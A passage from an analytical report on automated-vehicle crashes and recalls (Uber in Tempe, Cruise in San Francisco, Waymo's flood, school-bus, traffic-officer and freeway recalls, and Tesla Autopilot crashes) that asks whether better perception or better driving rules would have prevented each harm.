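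The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensor performance. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. Volvo's system used its own perception and its own braking rule, so the simulation does not separate the effect of repairing Uber's perception from that of repairing its braking rule.

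### Probable cause, and Uber's revised software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

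Uber's management contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

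The probable cause does not include the software's changing classifications, although a separate finding was that Uber failed to manage the risk they created. The reasoning is that a system under development will make mistakes, so its safety on public roads depends on the safeguards around it. An attentive operator could have prevented the crash even with the same software. But Uber's braking rule relied on the operator's attention and did little to ensure it.

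After the crash, Uber changed its software to consider that pedestrians might jaywalk, to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to brake without the previous delay. It also let the ADS brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. It claimed that this version would have classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 88 metres away, and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, preventing the crash.

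The claim is plausible, because a car at that speed needs about half of the 88 metres to stop. But Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew which situation the software had to handle. The new version also combined several changes with six months of development, so the result does not show which change was decisive.

### San Francisco: a pedestrian thrown into the lane

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), and had nobody on board. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) published Quinn Emanuel's report with a redacted version of Exponent's analysis as an annex.

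The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light and crossed Market Street when it turned green. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk on the far side against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her forward before she fell into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's driver left the scene.

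| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her |
| +1.78 | 0 mph | The car stops for less than 0.1 seconds |
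| +1.83 | Rising to a maximum of 7.7 mph | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +5.8 | – | The car detects a mismatch in its wheel rotation and begins an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | 0 mph | The car stops for good, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The Cruise software accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Before the impact, their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision. But when the software planned the car's own trajectory, it considered only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not what might happen if they collided. The car therefore continued to accelerate slightly after the Nissan hit the pedestrian in the next lane.

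Better perception would hardly have helped the car avoid the first impact, though earlier braking could have made it less severe. According to Exponent, the software would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at that moment, so even instant recognition would have left no time to spare.

A different braking rule could have prevented the impact. If the software had braked when it predicted a collision in the next lane, or as soon as that collision happened, the car would have had about two seconds more than it needed. The software already had all the information this rule requires. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figure of 0.78 seconds, unless the software would have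 waited until the pedestrian was clearly falling toward its lane.

Exponent also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the impact, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. This comparison is fair to Cruise, but it does not show what an ADS could have done, because the software had already predicted the conflict and did not need as long as a human to react.

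### The pull-over that dragged her

After a crash, Cruise's software chose a response based on the collision's severity. The car could make an emergency stop or, after a less severe collision, an "outermost lane stop", in which it moved to the edge of the road before stopping. Cruise designed this manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. After a minor sideswipe by another car, moving out of traffic could protect the passengers and other drivers.

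The software selected the outermost lane stop because its information was wrong in two ways.

- It registered a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. To locate an impact, the software used the tracked position of the object just before contact. By then, the relevant lidar sensors could see only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out toward the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car.
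- It did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane, because the stored map had the edge of that lane labelled incorrectly. The car therefore drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It had no separate indication that a person was under the car, so it continued to pull over.

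The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software classified the accumulated difference as a system malfunction and began an immediate stop. Exponent, however, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

Remote assistance offered little protection in those few seconds. The car began to pull over less than two seconds after the impact. According to notes from an internal Cruise interview, one remote assistant saw and heard "the bumps". Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening.

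If the software had correctly located the impact at the front, it would have chosen an emergency stop, which would have prevented the dragging. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, because its position already met the requirement for an outermost lane stop. The dragging therefore required both errors, making it an example of what ISO calls multiple-point functional insufficiencies.

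Better classification, however, would have made no difference. When Cruise's software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything except motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, even when it could not identify the object.

A better rule would also have prevented the dragging. It could have required the car to stay stopped after hitting anything in the vulnerable group until a person had checked the scene. The software had enough information to apply that rule, even with the wrong impact location and the wrong map. The existing rule was questionable anyway, because a person hit from the side can also end up under the car. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

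### The recall and the missing disclosure

In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall covering the ADS in 950 vehicles. In the recall report, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, Cruise described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should remain stationary, which could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary in the San Francisco crash. Either locating the impact correctly or changing the car's response to it could have had that effect.

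Regulators did not get a clear account of the dragging at first. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met officials on 3 October. In the meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise staff relied on a 45-second video and did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept those officials from seeing the video clearly. Later that day, Cruise showed the video without interruption to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the car's second movement and asked about it.

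The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that the department's stated reasons included the failure to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

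Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. Exponent also worked for Cruise and relied on data Cruise provided. Redactions in its annex hide much of how the collision software chose a response, so outsiders cannot fully check the technical account.

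### Better perception or a better rule?

| Harm | Perception corrected, rules unchanged | Rules corrected, perception unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: collision | Probably prevented by a stable, correct classification | Probably prevented by keeping earlier positions; made less severe by braking without delay |
| San Francisco: first impact | Probably not prevented | Prevented by braking for the collision in the next lane |
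| San Francisco: dragging | Prevented by locating the impact correctly, and probably by a correct map | Prevented by staying stationary after hitting a vulnerable road user |

In Tempe, Uber's software misperceived Herzberg for more than five seconds, and its rules kept the car going on the basis of that error. Its braking rule caused harm by withholding braking. In San Francisco, Cruise's software perceived the scene accurately until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Its longest-lasting error came after the car had stopped, and its pull-over rule caused harm by making the car move again.

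Both companies made their rules for safety reasons. Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for hazards that did not exist, and Cruise wanted to get a damaged or stopped car out of traffic. Either rule could be sensible if the car's information was correct and the other safeguards worked. In these crashes, Uber's software waited for an operator who was not watching, and Cruise's software moved a car without locating the person it had hit.

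Changing the rules also has drawbacks. A car that brakes hard at the first sign of an emergency will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and one that stays where it is after every impact will sometimes block traffic. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so that result provides little evidence about false alarms on the 45 mph road in Tempe.

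## Hazards the car detected but handled by the wrong rule

In Tempe and San Francisco, perception errors and specification errors were hard to separate. They are easier to separate in three Waymo recalls, because in each one cars slowed or stopped for a hazard and then drove on.

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in the United States has to describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. Waymo owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by sending them new software or restricting where they drive. It often leaves the cause field in its reports blank, so outsiders have to infer the cause from its descriptions of the defect and the remedy.

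| Recall | What the car detected | What it did next | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (26E026, 3,791 vehicles) | Water that might be impassable | Slowed and drove in | Where and when the cars operate |
| School buses (25E084, 3,067 vehicles) | A school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | Slowed or stopped, then moved off to get out of another vehicle's way | Which of two rules takes priority |
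| Officers directing traffic (26E087, 4,488 vehicles) | An officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then moved off after losing sight of the officer | How the software responds to manual traffic control |

### Flood water on a 40 mph road

In the recall report NHTSA published about the San Antonio flood, Waymo wrote that its cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a flooded lane that could be impassable.

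Slowing down is a good response to hazards that do less harm at lower speed. A car that hits an obstacle at 20 mph has a quarter of the energy it would have at 40 mph, so even a partial slowdown helps. But whether flood water carries a car away depends mostly on the depth and the current, so a car that enters deep water at 10 mph can be swept away just like one that enters at 30 mph.

The repair test suggests that the rule was at fault. The software had already detected that the water might be impassable, so a rule such as "stop before water unless it is clearly shallow" would have kept the car out. Better perception would have helped only if it had measured the depth and the software already had a rule to stop for water that was too deep. Waymo has not said whether such a rule existed. Cameras and lidar generally cannot see through muddy water, so an accurate measurement may have been impossible.

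This is therefore almost entirely a specification error, though the car was acting on an uncertain estimate and might have responded differently to a more certain one.

A robotaxi that stopped even for shallow water would block traffic whenever it rained heavily, and on a 40 mph road another driver could run into it. That danger may be why the defect concerns only faster roads, although Waymo gives no reason. If so, the developers gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic and too little to the water. Alternatively, they may have written a general rule to slow down for water and none for impassable water on fast roads. Waymo's description fits both explanations, so the fault could be a wrongly ranked rule or a missing one.

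As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they are allowed to drive, without changing the driving rules. Waymo could restrict its cars on the day of the flood, but a new driving rule takes time to write and test.

The restriction makes Waymo's cars less likely to encounter a flash flood, but nothing in the recall report suggests that a car would respond differently from the one in San Antonio if a flood reached a street Waymo had left open.

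On 4 April, 16 days before the event in the recall report, another unoccupied Waymo car ended up in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Traffic Technology Today. Waymo's chronology for NHTSA starts on 20 April and does not include it. The earlier car may have been on a slower road or failed for a different reason, but the event had already shown that high water could strand a robotaxi.

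Waymo had no final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, and the agency told it to file an amended report describing one (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). Waymo promised "additional software safeguards" and said it was limiting access to areas prone to flash floods during intense rain (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). Its San Antonio service was still suspended at that point. At the end of November, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) compared the flood remedy to Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, which also keeps cars away from a hazard they handle badly. The comparison is only weak evidence that the software fix was still missing, because the article was about other recalls.

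### School buses and the rule against being in the way

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's software had a rule for this, but it also had a rule to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The two rules could therefore conflict at a school bus, because the first gave the car a reason to wait and the second gave it a reason to move.

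According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car yielding to a school bus sometimes determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The rule against impeding was not new, but the cars began to behave this way only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo does not describe the change further. The new method may have predicted more often that a stopped bus was about to pull away, so a car waiting nearby would then appear to be in the bus's way.

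| Should the car wait for a school bus? | Does the software judge that it is impeding a priority vehicle? | Affected software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Waits | Waits |
| No | Yes | Moves | Moves |
| Yes | Yes | Moves | Waits |

The wrong ranking matters only in the last row. Before the August release, Waymo's cars apparently never encountered that situation at a school bus, or did so too rarely for anyone to notice. A developer could have tested each rule separately and found that both worked. The release exposed the conflict between them without changing either rule.

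A correct prediction would have prevented this behaviour, because the software would not have treated the car as being in the way. The car would also have waited, despite the wrong prediction, if the ranking had been correct. Waymo's stated remedy changes the ranking so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over "appropriately remaining stationary" for the bus.

This is the more durable fix because it doesn't require every future prediction to be right. It may still be awkward if an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, because the updated rule appears to keep the car stopped, although the word "appropriately" leaves Waymo some room for exceptions.

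Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm retracted. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

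Waymo also argued that the cars' sensors remained fully functional as they drove past, so the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. This helps protect a child in plain view, but a school bus can hide a child until they step in front of a passing car. A car that stays stopped protects that child without having to detect them. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a case in Austin where a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street.

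### Violations after the school-bus update

NHTSA had been investigating since 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), in response to a media report. According to NHTSA's later letter to Waymo, the Waymo car in that report approached from a side street on the right of a stopped bus and drove past it while the bus's lights were flashing and its stop arm was out.

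By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at times when students usually board or leave buses. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district said Waymo refused to stop operating near schools, and Waymo did not explain why.

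The district was in effect asking for a narrower ODD, the kind of restriction Waymo later adopted after the flood. School buses run on timetables, so they are easier to predict than flash floods. But the restriction would have taken cars off the road at busy times every school day, and by then Waymo had already installed its update.

The violations continued after the update. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students on a road with a 35 mph limit. According to the NTSB, its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

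The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, four human drivers passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, another human driver followed it, and nobody crashed.

The old ranking does not explain this event. The car stopped, requested help and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. It would not have needed help if its perception system had recognised the signals with enough confidence. A stricter rule might also have helped, such as requiring a second person's answer whenever the car's sensors suggested that a stop arm was out. We don't know whether the car had enough information to apply that rule. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "No" or what they could see.

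The car had responded correctly to its uncertainty by staying stopped, and remote assistance made its behaviour worse.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo finished installing the update. The Straits Times reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

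NHTSA's finding that most violations happened after the software update is less damning than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the period after that lasted almost 12 months. At a constant rate, about six out of seven violations would have happened after the update, even without allowing for school holidays or a growing fleet. A share only slightly above half could therefore mean that the rate had fallen a lot. NHTSA has not published the numbers needed to check this.

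Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because the months since March include the summer holidays and police do not cite every violation.

Still, many violations followed the update, which was supposed to keep the cars stationary. The new ranking may not have worked in every situation, or it may have worked and the remaining violations had other causes, such as the wrong answer in January. NHTSA's query is meant to find out why they happened.

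### How long an officer's signal lasts

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet, as Rivers reports.

The fullest account of the crash behind this recall is AutoSpies' summary of Waymo's filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when one of the police officers directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

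Waymo had probably reported this crash to NHTSA in May. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) omits the day but matches the month and most of the circumstances. In that report, a westbound Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, then entered it after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed a southbound car to enter. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the cars' front corners collided. Both cars had to be towed, and Waymo reported no injuries.

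The crash report does not mention that an officer had signalled the Waymo car to stop. Without this detail, the crash looks like a failure to yield to a car that came into view late. If the two accounts describe the same crash, the Waymo car should not have been in the intersection.

The Waymo car's recorded speed was 8 mph, and at that speed it could stop in little more than a metre once its brakes were fully applied. Its low speed did not prevent the collision because the Waymo car was already in or near the other car's path.

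Better sensors on the car would probably not have helped, because they could not have seen through a truck. Fixing the problem through perception would have required a view from somewhere else, such as a camera at the intersection.

A lack of memory is a more plausible explanation. AutoSpies comments that the car apparently "forgot" the instruction, but that is the website's interpretation. If the software discarded the signal when it lost sight of the officer, it made a similar mistake to Uber's software in Tempe, which discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. Keeping the signal in memory is not enough, however. The software also needs a rule about how long the signal remains valid. There are at least two possibilities:

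- Wait while an officer is visibly signalling the car to stop.
- Wait from the time an officer signals the car to stop until something cancels the signal.

The car behaves the same under both rules while the officer is in view, so a test that never blocks its view of the officer would not reveal the difference. When a truck passes in front of the officer, the car can go under the first rule but must keep waiting under the second.

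The cars most likely lacked a rule of the second kind. Under the first rule, a car would still have moved off even if it remembered the signal perfectly. Developers who adopted the second rule would have had to give the software a memory of the signal, since the rule cannot work without one. This is an inference, because public accounts of the update describe it only as improving how the cars respond to manual commands.

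The second rule is also hard to write, because developers have to decide what cancels a signal. A wave from the same officer clearly does. But the officer might wave the car on while a truck is in the way, or might leave, in which case the traffic lights would apply again. A car that waited indefinitely would block the traffic the officer was trying to keep moving. The car could contact remote assistance after a certain time, though the person answering might not be able to see the officer either.

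The software also has to decide whose signals count. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. An officer's signal takes priority over a traffic light but a passer-by's doesn't, so even software that ranks signals correctly has to recognize who is giving them.

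Waymo had to change its software because officers may direct traffic at almost any intersection after an accident or a power failure, and narrowing the ODD could not easily exclude these situations. It began installing the update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. According to AutoSpies, the recall came later partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. If so, they were still discussing the required behaviour months after the crash.

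### Gates and chains

In an earlier recall, Waymo reported that its cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers because of how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The first would be a perception error and the second probably a specification error. Waymo does not say how many collisions were of each type, so outsiders can learn little from the report about which error was involved.

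NHTSA asked about seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. Either a missed detection or a wrong prediction could plausibly explain collisions with objects like these. A chain across a driveway is thin enough for sensors to miss, while a car could detect a gate but wrongly predict that it would open.

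Waymo describes the remedy only as a new software update, which it installed on all 1,212 affected vehicles by 26 December 2024. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, which suggests some could still happen. The company decided on the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the last car received the update.

### What should allow a stopped car to move

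The rule for water in San Antonio allowed too high a speed, and the rule that held the car at the officer's intersection probably stopped applying too soon. In the school-bus failures, by contrast, Waymo's rule against impeding other vehicles overrode a reason to stay stopped. That could not happen in a planner that always uses the lowest speed its rules set.

Ranking errors have occurred at freeway construction zones as well as around school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes drives into these zones partly to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards.

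Developers could avoid the school-bus conflict by having their cars always follow the rule that sets the lowest speed, but the cars would then get stuck more often. For example, a car would not move out of an ambulance's way if any other rule required it to stay still. Stopped cars can also block traffic, as when robotaxis halted during power failures in San Francisco in December 2025 and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK.

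A less rigid approach is to specify, for each reason to stop, what evidence allows the car to move again. For a school bus, the lights must be off and the stop arm retracted. For an officer, the car could wait for a new signal or clear evidence that nobody is directing traffic any more. For flood water, the car would need evidence that the water is shallow, and would otherwise have to turn around or stay out. Losing sight of the hazard would not be enough in any of these cases, nor would predicting that the bus is about to leave.

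The same standard should apply to remote assistance. In Austin, a Waymo car drove past a school bus with both stop arms out after a remote agent mistakenly answered "No" to a single question about whether the bus's signals were active. Waymo could require the agent to confirm that the arms have retracted before the car proceeds, so that a mistaken "No" would leave it stopped.

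## Driving on at speed where the road is closed or blocked

In the flood, school-bus and hand-signal recalls, a car slowed or stopped for a hazard and then did the wrong thing. Other cars have kept or raised their speed toward a parked truck, a barrier or a closed lane because nothing triggered their software to slow them down. Two Tesla crashes in California in early 2018 are the clearest examples.

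Both Teslas were using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that the human driver was responsible for supervising at all times. The crashes are therefore a poor guide to the safety of driverless taxis, but the rule that set the cars' speed was simple enough to follow step by step.

### Culver City and Mountain View

On 22 January 2018, a fire truck stood in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City while its crew dealt with an earlier crash. A Tesla Model S with its cruise control set to 80 mph was following another vehicle in that lane at about 21 mph. The vehicle ahead moved into the next lane, and the Tesla accelerated. Three or four seconds after the lane change, it hit the back of the fire truck at about 31 mph, injuring nobody. The NTSB found that the collision warning came about half a second before impact and that the automatic emergency braking did not activate.

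Two months later, on 23 March, a Tesla Model X was following another car on US Route 101 in Mountain View, with a set speed of 75 mph. A paved triangle there separates a left-hand exit from the main road, and the painted lines along its sides can look like the edges of a lane. Autopilot steered into the triangle. The car ahead stayed in its lane, so the Tesla no longer had a vehicle to follow. In the last four seconds it sped up from about 62 to about 71 mph, then struck the barrier at the end of the triangle. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, and the driver died. A crash cushion in front of the barrier should have absorbed part of the impact, but an earlier crash had damaged it and the state had not yet repaired it.

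### Return to the set speed

Adaptive cruise control, the part of Autopilot that controls speed, works with two numbers. The driver chooses the set speed, and the software calculates the speed that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. The car aims for the lower of the two:

*v* = min { *v*<sub>set</sub>, *v*<sub>follow</sub> }

Here, the only term in the planner's speed formula that slows the car is *v*<sub>follow</sub>. When the vehicle ahead disappears, that term drops out and the car accelerates toward the set speed. In Culver City, the target speed jumped from about 21 mph to 80 mph.

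Usually this is what the driver wants, as when a slow truck turns off and the car picks up speed again. But a vehicle may also leave a lane because the lane is blocked, as the one in Culver City may have done. A human driver who sees the car ahead swerve away tends to look for the reason, whereas the cruise control responded only by lifting a limit on the car's speed.

Both cars had room to stop when they started to accelerate. The estimates below come from the recorded speeds and assume braking at 6 m/s², with no delay before the brakes act.

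| | Culver City | Mountain View |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the car lost the vehicle it was following | 21 mph | 62 mph |
| Distance to the obstacle at that point | About 40 metres | About 115 metres |
| Distance needed to stop | About 7 metres | About 64 metres |
| Actual speed at impact | 31 mph | 71 mph |
| Speed at impact if the car had simply held its speed | 21 mph | 62 mph |

A modest repair to the rule, holding the speed steady until the road was known to be clear, would have cut the impact energy by more than half in Culver City and by about a quarter in Mountain View, but it would not have prevented either crash. Correct perception would have prevented both, provided the car braked for what it detected. By the repair test, the crashes came mainly from perception errors, and the rule made them worse.

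In the Mountain View crash, the Tesla was no longer behind the car it had been following because it had already steered out of its lane by mistake. Correct lane detection would have kept it away from the barrier.

### Why the cars missed large stationary objects

A car could miss a stationary fire truck partly because of the radar that such systems relied on. Radar measures distance and closing speed well, but automotive radar of that period was much worse at measuring an object's height or exact sideways position. When a car travels at 60 mph, every stationary object ahead has a closing speed of 60 mph, whether it is a fire truck in the lane, a sign above it or a metal plate in the road surface. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, and needless sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. Developers therefore made their software discount many stationary reflections, especially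 those from objects it had never tracked in motion.

A camera can help tell a truck from a sign, but camera software at the time was designed to detect particular types of object, mainly the backs of vehicles. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed its collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash cushion like the one in Mountain View. In Culver City, the vehicle ahead also hid much of the fire truck until a few seconds before the crash.

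Tesla knew about this limitation and warned in its owner's manual that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle it was following moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph. The car in Culver City was going much slower than that. Discounting stationary objects was thus partly a design choice. Under ISO 21448, this would be an insufficiency of specification at element level, because the developers had not required the detector to find everything the car could hit.

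### The NTSB's causes and later changes

The NTSB attributed the Culver City crash partly to the driver, who failed to respond because he was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention, and his use of the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Autopilot had been on for almost 14 minutes before the crash, and the car sensed his hands on the steering wheel for only 51 seconds of that time.

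The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Mountain View crash was that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle and the driver didn't respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too heavily on the system. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention contributed to the crash.

Neither probable cause includes the car's return to its set speed. This makes sense for driver assistance, since the driver is meant to catch such mistakes, and an attentive driver could have braked in both crashes. As a result, the findings put more pressure on Tesla to monitor drivers than to change how the car chose its speed.

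The largest later remedy focused on drivers. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years and identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether those measures were enough.

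In 2021 Tesla also began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras. It later presented software that estimates which parts of the surrounding space are occupied without identifying the objects in them first, which could in principle detect a crash cushion as readily as a car. Another update made cars slow down when they detected emergency lights at night on fast roads, but it would not have helped in Culver City, where the crash happened in daylight.

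Regulation has changed more slowly. A rule that NHTSA adopted in 2024 requires new cars, by September 2029, to have automatic emergency braking that can stop for a stationary vehicle. The rule covers only vehicles and pedestrians, so a car could comply with it and still hit a barrier. Adaptive cruise control is still designed to return to its set speed when the road ahead appears clear.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

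Waymo's cars have no human supervisor and choose their own target speed, but a closed lane can mislead them in a similar way. Road crews mark the start of a closure with signs and cones. The lane beyond the cones may be empty for a long way before the first worker or machine, so little there would cause the planner to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One Waymo car enters a closed construction zone in Phoenix |
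| 19 April | Five more do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on recall 26E035, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software; its cars begin returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break |
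| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo told NHTSA that the six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". This can work well for planned closures, because the operator can send its cars information about a closed ramp before they reach it, so they don't have to read the sign.

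The Bay Area cars, by contrast, were already on the freeway and entered the closed lane by driving between the cones that separated it from theirs. Information about ramp closures would not necessarily have stopped them.

Seven cars made this mistake on one day. When a human driver misreads a confusing set of cones, the next driver may still read them correctly. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so if one misreads a layout, others are likely to do the same, as with the towed pickup in Phoenix. The risk remains until Waymo closes the road to its cars or somebody moves the cones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo later described its freeway problems as "largely isolated incidents". That may be accurate if it means that few locations cause trouble, but the whole fleet is at risk at each of those locations.

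### Wrong priority "and/or" failure to recognise

Waymo reported the first freeway recall on 12 June, according to the acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026). In the version of the filing dated 17 June, Waymo wrote that its cars might "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the zone, or both, although it left the field for the cause blank.

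The wording allows three explanations, and each calls for a different repair.

| Explanation | What the software got wrong | Repair that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority only | It recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it | A better rule |
| Failure to recognise only | It treated the closed lane as open | Better perception |
| Both together | It suspected a closure, but the other hazard outweighed that suspicion | Possibly either one |

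The Phoenix events fit the second explanation, since Waymo mentions only a failure to recognise the signs. It repeats the whole "and/or" phrase for the Bay Area. The seven cars may have failed in different ways, or Waymo may not have been able to tell the two failures apart.

An invented example shows why separating them can be hard. Suppose the planner compares the costs of two choices. Staying in the open lane, close behind a car that is braking hard, has a cost of 40. Entering a construction zone has a cost of 100, but the software is only partly convinced that the next lane is closed, so it multiplies that cost by the probability *p* of a closure. The car moves over if

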